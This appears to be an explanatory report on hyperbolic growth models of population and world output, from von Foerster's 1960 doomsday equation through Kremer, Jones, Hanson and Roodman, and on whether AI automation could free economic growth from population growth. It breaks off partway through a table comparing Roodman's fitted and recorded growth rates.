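# Hyperbolic growth models and the claim that automation could free economic growth from population growth

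## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the terms of the debate

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity grows faster as it gets larger, so much so that the equation for it reaches infinity at a finite date. Since 1960, researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the human population and to the output of the world economy. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. The loop broke in the twentieth century, as richer societies began to have fewer children. Several economists and AI theorists argue that machines able to do human work, including research, could restore the loop, and that growth would then no longer depend on the number of people.

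### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known of these curves appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of the world population over two millennia and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American researcher in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

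They began with the standard equation for a population, dN/dt = aN, in which N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and his students proposed the opposite for humans. People communicate and can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might keep its members alive more successfully. They therefore made a proportional to N^(1/k), where k is a constant, and solved the equation. A least-squares fit to the data then gave

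N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical deviation of the data from this curve was about 7%, and the margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years either way. The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November. The choice of the exact day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

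The date has passed, and researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). In July 2026 the United Nations estimated the world population at about 8.3 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, while the 1960 formula gives more than 500 billion for the same month. Moving the singularity later by the full 5.5-year margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 31 billion.

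It is hard to tell how seriously the authors meant the article. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether it was a warning, a satire of population fears or a mathematical trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. The authors did recommend that humanity cut its birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

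Accounts differ on when the population diverged from the hyperbolic curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) places the start of the divergence in the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds it evident from the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily says the population fell behind the forecast only around 1993. Part of the difference is between the growth rate and the size of the population. The formula implies growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.9% in 1993, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s and then declined. The population itself took decades longer to fall below the curve.

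In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the population boom owed less to births than to falling mortality, above all among children, and that death rates could not keep falling at the same pace. Von Foerster and his students had combined births and deaths into a single number, so their equation could not account for that limit. They had also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and they took this convergence as a reason for confidence. The convergence showed that the curve had been stable under past data, but did not show that it would hold if the causes behind the data changed.

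Later figures also show that a hyperbola fits the population over a shorter period. Yakovenko refitted the curve with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If N = C/(t₀ − t), then 1/N plotted against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t₀. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 growth was much slower and follows a different curve, so no single hyperbola fits the two millennia of the 1960 data. After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, which already looks doubtful. The UN estimate for 2026 is above that figure (he used World Bank data, which run slightly lower), and the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

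### Growth rates and the exponent B

The same mathematics applies to economic output. The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when comparing different years. Below, "growth rate" refers to total output unless the text specifies output per person.

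Let Y be output. A single equation covers exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, which is aY^B. The exponent B therefore measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B = 0, the growth rate is the constant a, and the solution is exponential:

Y(t) = Y₀ e^(at)

Here Y₀ is output at the start. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and the solution is

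Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − B g₀ t)^(1/B)

where g₀ = aY₀^B is the growth rate at the start. The bracket shrinks to zero when t = 1/(B g₀), and at that date Y is infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. If B is below 0, growth slows as the economy gets larger and no singularity occurs.

If B = 1 and growth starts at 1% a year, the solution is Y = Y₀ / (1 − t/100). Output doubles after 50 years, again after another 25 and again after another 12.5, and the solution goes to infinity at 100 years. Each doubling of output doubles the growth rate and so halves the time to the next doubling. Under exponential growth at 1% a year, every doubling takes about 70 years.

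| Years from start | Output at a constant 1% | Output with B = 1 | Growth rate with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

A small B is much harder to detect. With B = 0.1 and the same starting rate, the first doubling takes 67 years, compared with 69 for a true exponential, and the singularity is 1,000 years away. Researchers could hardly tell the two apart from a century of data with ordinary fluctuations, which is one reason they use very long historical series in the debate.

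The 1960 population curve has B = 1/k, or about 1.01, so the growth rate of population was almost exactly proportional to its size. For world output between the years 1 and 1973, *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that a curve proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)² fits well, which corresponds to B = 0.5. The strict hyperbolic growth hypothesis is that the growth rate of world output rose roughly in proportion to its size from the Neolithic to the twentieth century, with B near 1. Looser versions require only that B was above 0.

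Hyperbolic growth is distinct from super-exponential and explosive growth. Super-exponential growth is any growth that eventually exceeds every exponential, whether or not it reaches infinity at a finite date. Explosive growth here means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, which would double the economy in under three years. Growth at a steady 35% a year would be explosive but not hyperbolic, and growth could be hyperbolic for centuries, as the table suggests, before it became explosive.

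### What a singularity means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing the economy before the date of the singularity. That date does not show how the equation will fail, or how far output will have risen when it does.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbolic population curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that the population's feedback on its own growth rate is still small. Close to the singularity, both the population and the feedback are large, so the approximation breaks down before the date it was used to calculate.

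Small changes to the equation can also remove the infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same equation as a model of AI software that speeds up AI research. If there is a fixed delay before each improvement is put to use, however short, growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. It is still super-exponential, because the logarithm of software quality itself grows exponentially. Someone living through the early decades of either process might notice no difference. Growth could therefore accelerate a great deal even if output cannot become infinite, and a good hyperbolic fit is not evidence that the acceleration will last until the calculated date.

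### Production, machines and ideas

The equation with B describes a pattern and leaves its causes open. For causes, economists use a production function, an equation that gives output from the inputs that produce it. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much capital contributes to output. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If α is one third, a common textbook value, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because each worker has twice the equipment but there are no more workers to use it.

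Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that its stock grows when people reinvest output. For example, a steel mill can supply the steel for another mill. Labour in a modern economy is not accumulable in this sense, because higher output does not by itself produce more workers. In the premodern economy it arguably did, because more food let more children survive. Michael Kremer's model of long-run growth builds on that link.

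Technology differs from capital and labour because it is nonrival, meaning that everyone can use an idea at once. A tractor can work only one field at a time, but every tractor factory in the world can use the same design. To double its output of tractors, a country must double its factories, machines and workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it makes B above 0 possible.

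In the Cobb-Douglas case, if a fixed share of output goes into each accumulable input and buys it at a constant price, whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic depends on the sum of those inputs' exponents.

- If only capital is accumulable, the sum is α. This is below 1, so growth slows down over time unless labour or technology grows for some other reason.
- If machines can also do the work of L, the sum is α + (1 − α) = 1. Growth is then exponential, with a constant population and fixed technology.
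- If output can buy better technology as well, the exponent of A brings the sum to 2. Growth is hyperbolic, with B = 0.5.

The last case depends heavily on the assumption of a constant price. If each new idea takes more research than the one before, the effective exponent on technology is smaller, and the sum may be only slightly above 1. Also, output can currently buy technology only by paying for researchers, whose number depends on the population. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI. When reinvestment can enlarge the labour force because AI systems are part of it, standard models with increasing returns generally produce super-exponential growth. The same review argues that growth could become explosive even without increasing returns, if the stock of AI workers expanded fast enough.

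All of this assumes that machines can replace people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. The scarce input limits output if the elasticity is below 1, but producers can do without it if the elasticity is above 1. Cobb-Douglas is the borderline case, with an elasticity of 1. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, which matter equally and together produce one unit of output. Capital then rises a hundredfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.98 units, and more capital can never raise it past 2. With an elasticity of 1, it rises to 10. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to about 30, and would still be 25 without any labour. Much of the disagreement about automation is over which of these cases is most realistic, and whether the answer for factories also holds for research.

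### The decoupling claim

Total output grows when there are more people, when each person produces more, or both. For small changes, its growth rate is the growth rate of output per person plus the growth rate of the population. If world output rises by 3% in a year and the population by 1%, output per person rises by about 2%. Population growth alone can raise total output without making the average person richer.

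Many economists hold that output per person also depends, in the long run, on population growth, because new ideas need researchers and researchers come from the population. This theory, called semi-endogenous growth, implies that living standards would stop rising, or rise ever more slowly, once the population stopped growing. The UN projects that population growth will stop in the 2080s.

The decoupling claim is that machines could remove this dependence. Once machines can replace people in both production and research, output per person can keep growing indefinitely even if the population is constant or falling. This claim requires only a steady growth rate above zero. A stronger version holds that the growth rate would itself rise with output, so that B would again be above 0, with machines replacing people in the old loop. Some authors go further and expect growth to become explosive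 within decades. Evidence for the basic claim is not necessarily evidence for the stronger ones. None of these claims is about distribution, since output per person is an average and can rise while many people gain nothing.

The argument that automation could free economic growth from population growth has several steps, and each is open to challenge. It assumes that a larger population once made growth faster. Curves fitted to world output seem to support this, but the premodern figures are partly guesses. If population and economic growth did reinforce each other, the end of that feedback in the twentieth century needs an explanation, and so does the fact that growth continued afterwards while the number of researchers multiplied. Automating production might raise the growth rate temporarily or permanently, depending on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Automating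 research adds a feedback whose strength depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Even a strong feedback could stall on tasks that machines do badly or on inputs, such as energy and time for experiments, that more intelligence cannot quickly supply. Current data on output, productivity and AI research offer a first check on whether any of this has begun.

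## How more people could mean faster growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, introduced the standard model of the loop between people and ideas by combining two older assumptions. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that available technology, especially in farming, limits the size of the population. Simon Kuznets in 1960 and Julian Simon from 1977 had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Under Malthus's assumption alone, population follows technology, but nothing makes technology speed up. Adding the second assumption makes population growth hyperbolic.

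Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, but with a different motive for invention. He followed the economist Ester Boserup, who held that people adopt new methods when the population outgrows what the old ones can feed. Kremer objected that, if so, people should have invented less as they became richer, but income and the rate of technological change rose together over most of history. In his own model, the rate of invention depends on the number of people rather than on hardship.

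### Kremer's model step by step

Output in the model depends on people and land:

Y = A N^a T^(1−a)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with N people and T land, and A is again the level of technology. The exponent a now belongs to labour, and 1−a is land's share. The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by N gives output per person:

y = A / N^(1−a)

If technology stays the same, more people means less land for each of them, and output per person falls.

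The next step is Malthusian. Above some level of income, ȳ, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. This level need not be the bare physical minimum, and it can differ between countries. In the simple version of the model the population adjusts at once, so income per person is always ȳ. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for N gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−a))

If a is 2/3, the exponent is 3, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people, and a doubling supports eight times as many. People are no richer on average, because the larger population absorbs the whole gain.

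The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and each invention raises technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = cN

Here c is research productivity per person. Because technology is nonrival, ten times as many inventors give everyone ten times as many inventions.

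According to the Malthusian equation, population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. Combining this with the equation for invention gives

(dN/dt)/N = cN/(1−a)

The population's growth rate is thus proportional to its size. If 100 million people increase by 0.05% a year, a billion people increase by 0.5%. This gives an economic explanation for the hyperbola that von Foerster and his students fitted in 1960. Total output is ȳN, so it grows at the same rate as the population, and the exponent B is 1 for both. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, both would have grown exponentially.

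The model does not imply that populous countries are richer or grow faster than small ones, because countries can copy each other's inventions. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (today the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. The fact that some poor, crowded countries have invented little is not a decisive objection either, because people may invent more when they are richer. In that case, a chance increase in population raises invention by adding inventors but reduces it by lowering everyone's income. With a land share of one third, total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

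### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a constant number of people can keep technology growing at a constant rate, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses a more general equation, which Kremer had already taken over from Jones's earlier work. In the notation of this report's subject it is the ideas production function:

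dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β)

E is research effort, and the equation omits a constant that only sets the units. λ measures how much research output rises with research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0. If β is 1 instead, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year, so the growth rate of technology declines.

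Before there were professional researchers, the obvious stand-in for research effort is the population, so let E = N. The growth rate of technology is then N^λ A^(−β). The Malthusian equation makes A proportional to N^(1−a), and substituting this shows that the growth rate of population is proportional to

N^(λ − β(1−a))

The exponent in this expression is B. It is above 0, and growth is hyperbolic, only if

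λ/(1−a) > β

A larger population supplies more inventors, but feeding it requires more advanced technology, which makes the next idea harder to find. The smaller land's share in production, the less technology has to improve to feed more people.

With a = 2/3 and λ = 1, the left side is 3. Modern data suggest β is about 3.1, just large enough to reverse the result. The table gives B for this and other cases, all with λ = 1.

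| Land's share (1−a) | B if β = 0 | B if β = 1 | B if β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

When B is −0.03, growth is close to exponential, because a thousandfold increase in population would lower the growth rate by only about a fifth. If land's share is 0.3, growth is technically hyperbolic, but doubling the population raises the growth rate by only 5% of its previous value. Kremer called one third a generous estimate of land's share, since landlords usually took less than half of the crop and even very poor economies produced things other than food. He used 0.1 as an example of land's share in an economy that also has capital.

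Choosing a different λ would not change the requirement that land's share be below about 32%, because the requirement depends on the ratio of β to λ. When technology grows at a steady rate, that rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so we can estimate only this ratio from data on the two growth rates. A lower λ therefore requires a proportionally lower estimate of β.

Jones shows that if the condition fails, technology keeps improving and the population keeps growing, but people never become permanently richer, because the scarcity of land cancels each gain. Such an economy has no industrial revolution. The nonrivalry of ideas is therefore necessary but not sufficient for accelerating growth in this kind of model.

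There are good reasons not to apply the modern β to the distant past. It reflects a period in which specialists did much of the research and their number grew far faster than the population. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) find that US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the growth rate of productivity has fallen by less than half. They measure effort as spending on research and similar work, divided by the wages of skilled workers. Nobody can construct such a series for Bronze Age farmers and smiths. Kremer obtained a much lower value, β = 0.6 with λ = 1.2, by assuming that technology grew at 2% a year and population at 1% in the modern period, and requiring B to equal 1 in the Malthusian period. He used population growth where Bloom and colleagues use the growth of research effort, and his requirement for B assumed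 the historical pattern that β would have to explain.

A β of 3.1 also fits Kremer's historical figures badly unless something else changed. With a land share of one third, it implies a nearly constant population growth rate, but in his data the rate rose from 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BCE to 0.83% after 1900. Either β was lower, land mattered less, or research effort grew faster than the number of people. In a simulation by Jones, the number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of about 110,000 between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. Population growth contributes a factor of 108, and the effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones contributes a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from property rights and other institutions that let inventors earn a larger share of output. Hyperbolic growth is therefore possible under the theory but not guaranteed, and the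 case for it rests on historical evidence.

### Population growth against population size

Kremer's first test used estimates of the world population at 37 dates, starting a million years ago. Most of the estimates came from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For each date, he compared the size of the population with its average growth rate until the next date. The model implies that the growth rate should be proportional to the size of the population. If technology had grown independently of population, the growth rate would be the same at every population size.

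In the fitted line, each additional billion people was associated with a population growth rate 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03, and the intercept was practically zero. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. For 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, the line gives growth of 0.85% a year, and the recorded rate was 0.83%. For 1980 it gives 2.3%, compared with a recorded 1.8%, because growth had begun to slow. Kremer attributed the slowdown to rising incomes, which lead people to have fewer children.

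He then repeated the regression in several ways:

- Without the dates before 200 BCE, the slope was 0.54.
- When he gave long periods more weight than short ones, the slope was 0.50, but population size accounted for only 62% of the variation.
- Three other sets of world population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.
- When he let the data determine B, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, although he warned that they were imprecise.

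Random errors in the old figures do not explain the result, because they would make small populations appear to grow quickly. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth until the next date looks too fast. Systematic errors are a greater danger, because all the figures might share the same assumptions about the past.

Another difficulty is that recent centuries strongly influence the slope. In a preliminary draft of *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) found that the hyperbolic fit changed a lot when he left out the modern dates. He also noted that three separate exponentials fit the data remarkably well: growth of 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since then. On that reading, the growth rate jumped twice, with agriculture and with industry, and the loop need not have operated in between.

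Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He pointed out that population growth rose well before industrialisation, from an average of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073% between the year 1 and 1600. This supports his model only weakly, because the world had about 270 million people on average in the later period, for which his regression line gives growth of nearly 0.14% a year, about twice the recorded rate.

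Even a perfect fit would not establish that population was the cause. Technology might have accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier. But if population had no effect, each doubling of technology would have to raise technology's growth rate eightfold to reproduce the historical pattern. Kremer rejected this because technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such acceleration. He conceded that a variable growing exponentially could replace population in the regression at some growth rates, but he saw few economic quantities that had grown this way. Comparing separate societies avoids this problem because the same amount of time has passed in all of them.

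### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted and the sea flooded several land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer treated the separation as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people, so they should have advanced faster and become more densely populated.

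The technological ranking of regions in 1500 was as the model implies. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. The people of Australia were hunter-gatherers. The people of Tasmania, according to Kremer, lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the bone needle. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which by his figures has only about 680 square kilometres of land, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

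| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds are evidence against pure chance, but they don't show that population was the cause rather than something else large landmasses have more of, such as plants and animals suitable for farming. Birchenall, following the geographer Jared Diamond, makes this objection to the comparison between Eurasia and the other regions. Climate matters as well. More than half of Australia is desert, while most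 of Tasmania has good rainfall, which may be why the estimates of their densities overlap.

The last column of the table is a weaker test than it appears, because Kremer chose the value of c/(1−a) that gives the correct density for the Old World. Only the other regions can confirm the model. The model fits Australia and Tasmania, where density hardly changed, but predicts less than a sixth of the recorded density for the Americas. The chosen value is also more than six times the one suggested by his regression, and raising it by just 1% would make the predicted Old World density infinite before 1500. Kremer acknowledged the poor fit for the Americas and the sensitivity to starting conditions. With a larger starting population and sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

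Birchenall proposed comparing the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa instead of the whole Old World. Both run north to south across the equator, both had few plants and animals suitable for farming, and the Sahara partly isolated Africa from Eurasia. Africa had more people than the Americas and faster population growth after agriculture began, but in his account it had no large cities when Europeans arrived. Teotihuacán, in Mexico, was among the world's ten largest cities in the year 400. He also took Africans' high genetic diversity as a sign that Africa had the largest population before agriculture, although farming began later there than elsewhere.

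This comparison weakens Kremer's case but does not overturn it. Cities are only one measure of technology, and Africans smelted iron long before 1500, while people in the Americas did not. Genetic diversity reflects the age of a population as well as its size, as Birchenall notes, and current methods cannot separate the two effects.

### Later tests of population size and innovation

Anthropologists have since tested the same idea on smaller societies, usually by counting tools and the parts of each tool. Besides producing more inventors, a larger group may be less likely to lose a skill, because more people know it. Kline and Boyd found in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* that islands with small populations had simpler fishing equipment around the time of early European contact. Islands suit the question because their populations are easy to define, and because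 these islanders had a common cultural origin and similar marine environments.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, by Mark Collard and colleagues, compares 40 farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. It remained the only significant factor when the researchers allowed for the risk of food shortages. However, in *Tool use as adaptation*, the same researchers found that environmental risk was the best predictor of toolkits among North American hunter-gatherers. People in riskier places may need more specialised tools, however many people live there.

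Other researchers reject the population explanation for prehistory altogether. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes the evidence from both Tasmania and Oceania. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) also criticizes the mathematical models behind the population explanation. Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), adds that no archaeological data show population size directly influencing the rate of innovation. Tasmania, the most striking case in Kremer's comparison, is a doubtful example of decline. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* points out that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools but continued to make more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

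That article also reports an experiment in which successive participants built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Those who saw more planes had better designs available to copy, but flight distances improved only in the groups with a single predecessor, possibly because seeing several designs at once overloaded people's memory. The experiment shows that having more ideas available need not speed up improvement, but it is a poor guide to economic history, because a paper plane needs no division of labour and nobody had years to study a design.

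A more serious limitation for growth models is that most of the field studies measure how much technology a society has, while in Kremer's model population affects how fast technology improves. Larger populations would tend to have more technology even if population had no effect on invention, because better technology feeds more people. In most of the farming societies reviewed in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, the population expanded after people had adopted new practices. That sequence supports the Malthusian half of the loop but does not test whether larger populations improve technology faster.

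The relevant population may also be smaller than the number of people alive. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes a recent view that innovation depends less on headcount than on the "effective" population, which reflects how diverse a group is and how well its members are connected. This poses a problem for models that treat the whole world as one pool of inventors. Korotayev answers in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that most people already lived in a single network of societies several thousand years ago, although it covered little of the Earth's land. Part of his evidence for the network is the hyperbolic growth of world population, so his argument is circular if the network is also needed to explain that growth. He also estimates that a major innovation took centuries to spread through the network before the year 1, but only decades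 in the second millennium. Growth could therefore have accelerated because contact improved as well as because population rose, and world population figures alone cannot separate the two causes.

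## Curves fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer worked with population because he had no series of world output that went back as far. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long constructed one that started a million years ago. Growth in his series speeds up enormously, which may have happened in a few jumps between long periods of steady growth, or continuously as the economy got larger. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted a model of separate jumps, in which growth speeds up again only if something comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution happens. David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger.

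### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described history as a series of exponential "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. He used De Long's series but replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

Hanson's first version adds up four exponentials. All four grow from the start, but the fastest begin so small that they make no visible difference for most of history. When a faster one overtakes the rest, the whole economy starts to grow at roughly its rate. Hanson compared this to a small new sector that keeps growing at its own speed until it dominates the old economy.

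| Mode | Doubling time (sum of four) | Largest from | Doubling time (three modes) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the mode with a doubling time of 58 years. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. His second version therefore has three modes and combines an old mode x with a new mode y as follows:

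C = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the sum of x and y. The growth rate of C is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^p and y^p, so a high p makes the change sudden and a low p makes it gradual. The best fit has p = 2.4 for the change to farming and p = 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise as much, or nearly 70 of its doubling times, and reaches 50% only in 2020. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

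He then asked what another transition would look like. In the three-mode version, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next transition repeated one of these ratios, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later cited a doubling time of about two weeks in his book *Superintelligence*.

The range is uncertain because it rests on only three ratios, one of which compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The four-exponential version gives anything from under three weeks to four years. The timing is just as uncertain. If each mode multiplies output by a similar factor before the next one arrives, the three-mode version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if the comparison is with animal brains. A different assumption about what the modes share gives dates between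 2067 and 2120. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The model with four exponentials predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicts only a 22-fold rise, because it puts the change to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. The closer prediction is still for growth within a mode that had already begun, so it does not test whether the model can predict a new mode.

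### Roodman's random growth process

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started from the equation with the exponent B and added random shocks. A plague or an early invention can shift the whole later course of growth, so an economy might take off a thousand years sooner or later under the same underlying law. His equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

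Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term, sY^(1+B), represents output that people reinvest in producing more, and s sets its scale. The second, δY, allows for steady gains or steady losses, such as lost knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random step up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Without the last two terms, the equation is the hyperbolic one from the start of the report. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, using mathematics that William Feller worked out in 1951 and economists later applied to finance.

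He built his own GWP series by multiplying estimates of population and output per person. For 10,000 BCE he used 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 GWP had reached $73.6 trillion. His preferred sample starts in 10,000 BCE because he thought innovation worked differently before humans had language. After 1950 it uses only one figure per decade, plus 2019, because short-term ups and downs in annual data could bias the estimate of B. This leaves 36 figures and 35 intervals between them.

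The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. This supports the looser versions of the hyperbolic growth hypothesis but not the strict one, in which B is near 1.

Starting from the GWP of 2019, half of the possible paths reach infinity by 2047. Roodman calls this an explosion, meaning a finite-time singularity and not merely growth above 30% a year. The 95% range for this median date is 16 years either way, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. These figures take for granted that the equation is correct. They include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fitted constants, but not the possibility that growth follows some other law. The choice of data alone moves the date by three decades:

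| Data from | Figures after 1950 | B | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Annual | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

The date also depends on the preferred fit's expected growth rate at the 2019 level of GWP, which is about 7% a year, whereas output in Roodman's series grew by 2.9% that year. Without random shocks, the time to the singularity is 1/(B g₀), where g₀ is the starting growth rate. With B = 0.55, starting growth of 7% puts the singularity about 25 years away, and the random shocks move the median to 28. Starting growth of 2.9% would put it more than 60 years away, in the early 2080s.

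### How surprising each new figure was

Roodman's companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), describes a test of whether the equation could have predicted later data. For 1820, he fitted the equation only to the figures up to 1700, simulated many possible paths from 1700 to 1820, and found the recorded figure's percentile among them. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high one would not make the next more likely to be high.

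The recorded GWP for 1820, $741 billion, is at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the earlier part of the industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 are all at low percentiles. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the equation implies.

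The fit to the whole series shows the same pattern. The next table compares recorded growth with the rate at which his preferred equation, without shocks, would produce the same rise in output.

| Period | Recorded growth per year | Growth per year in the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 0.28% |
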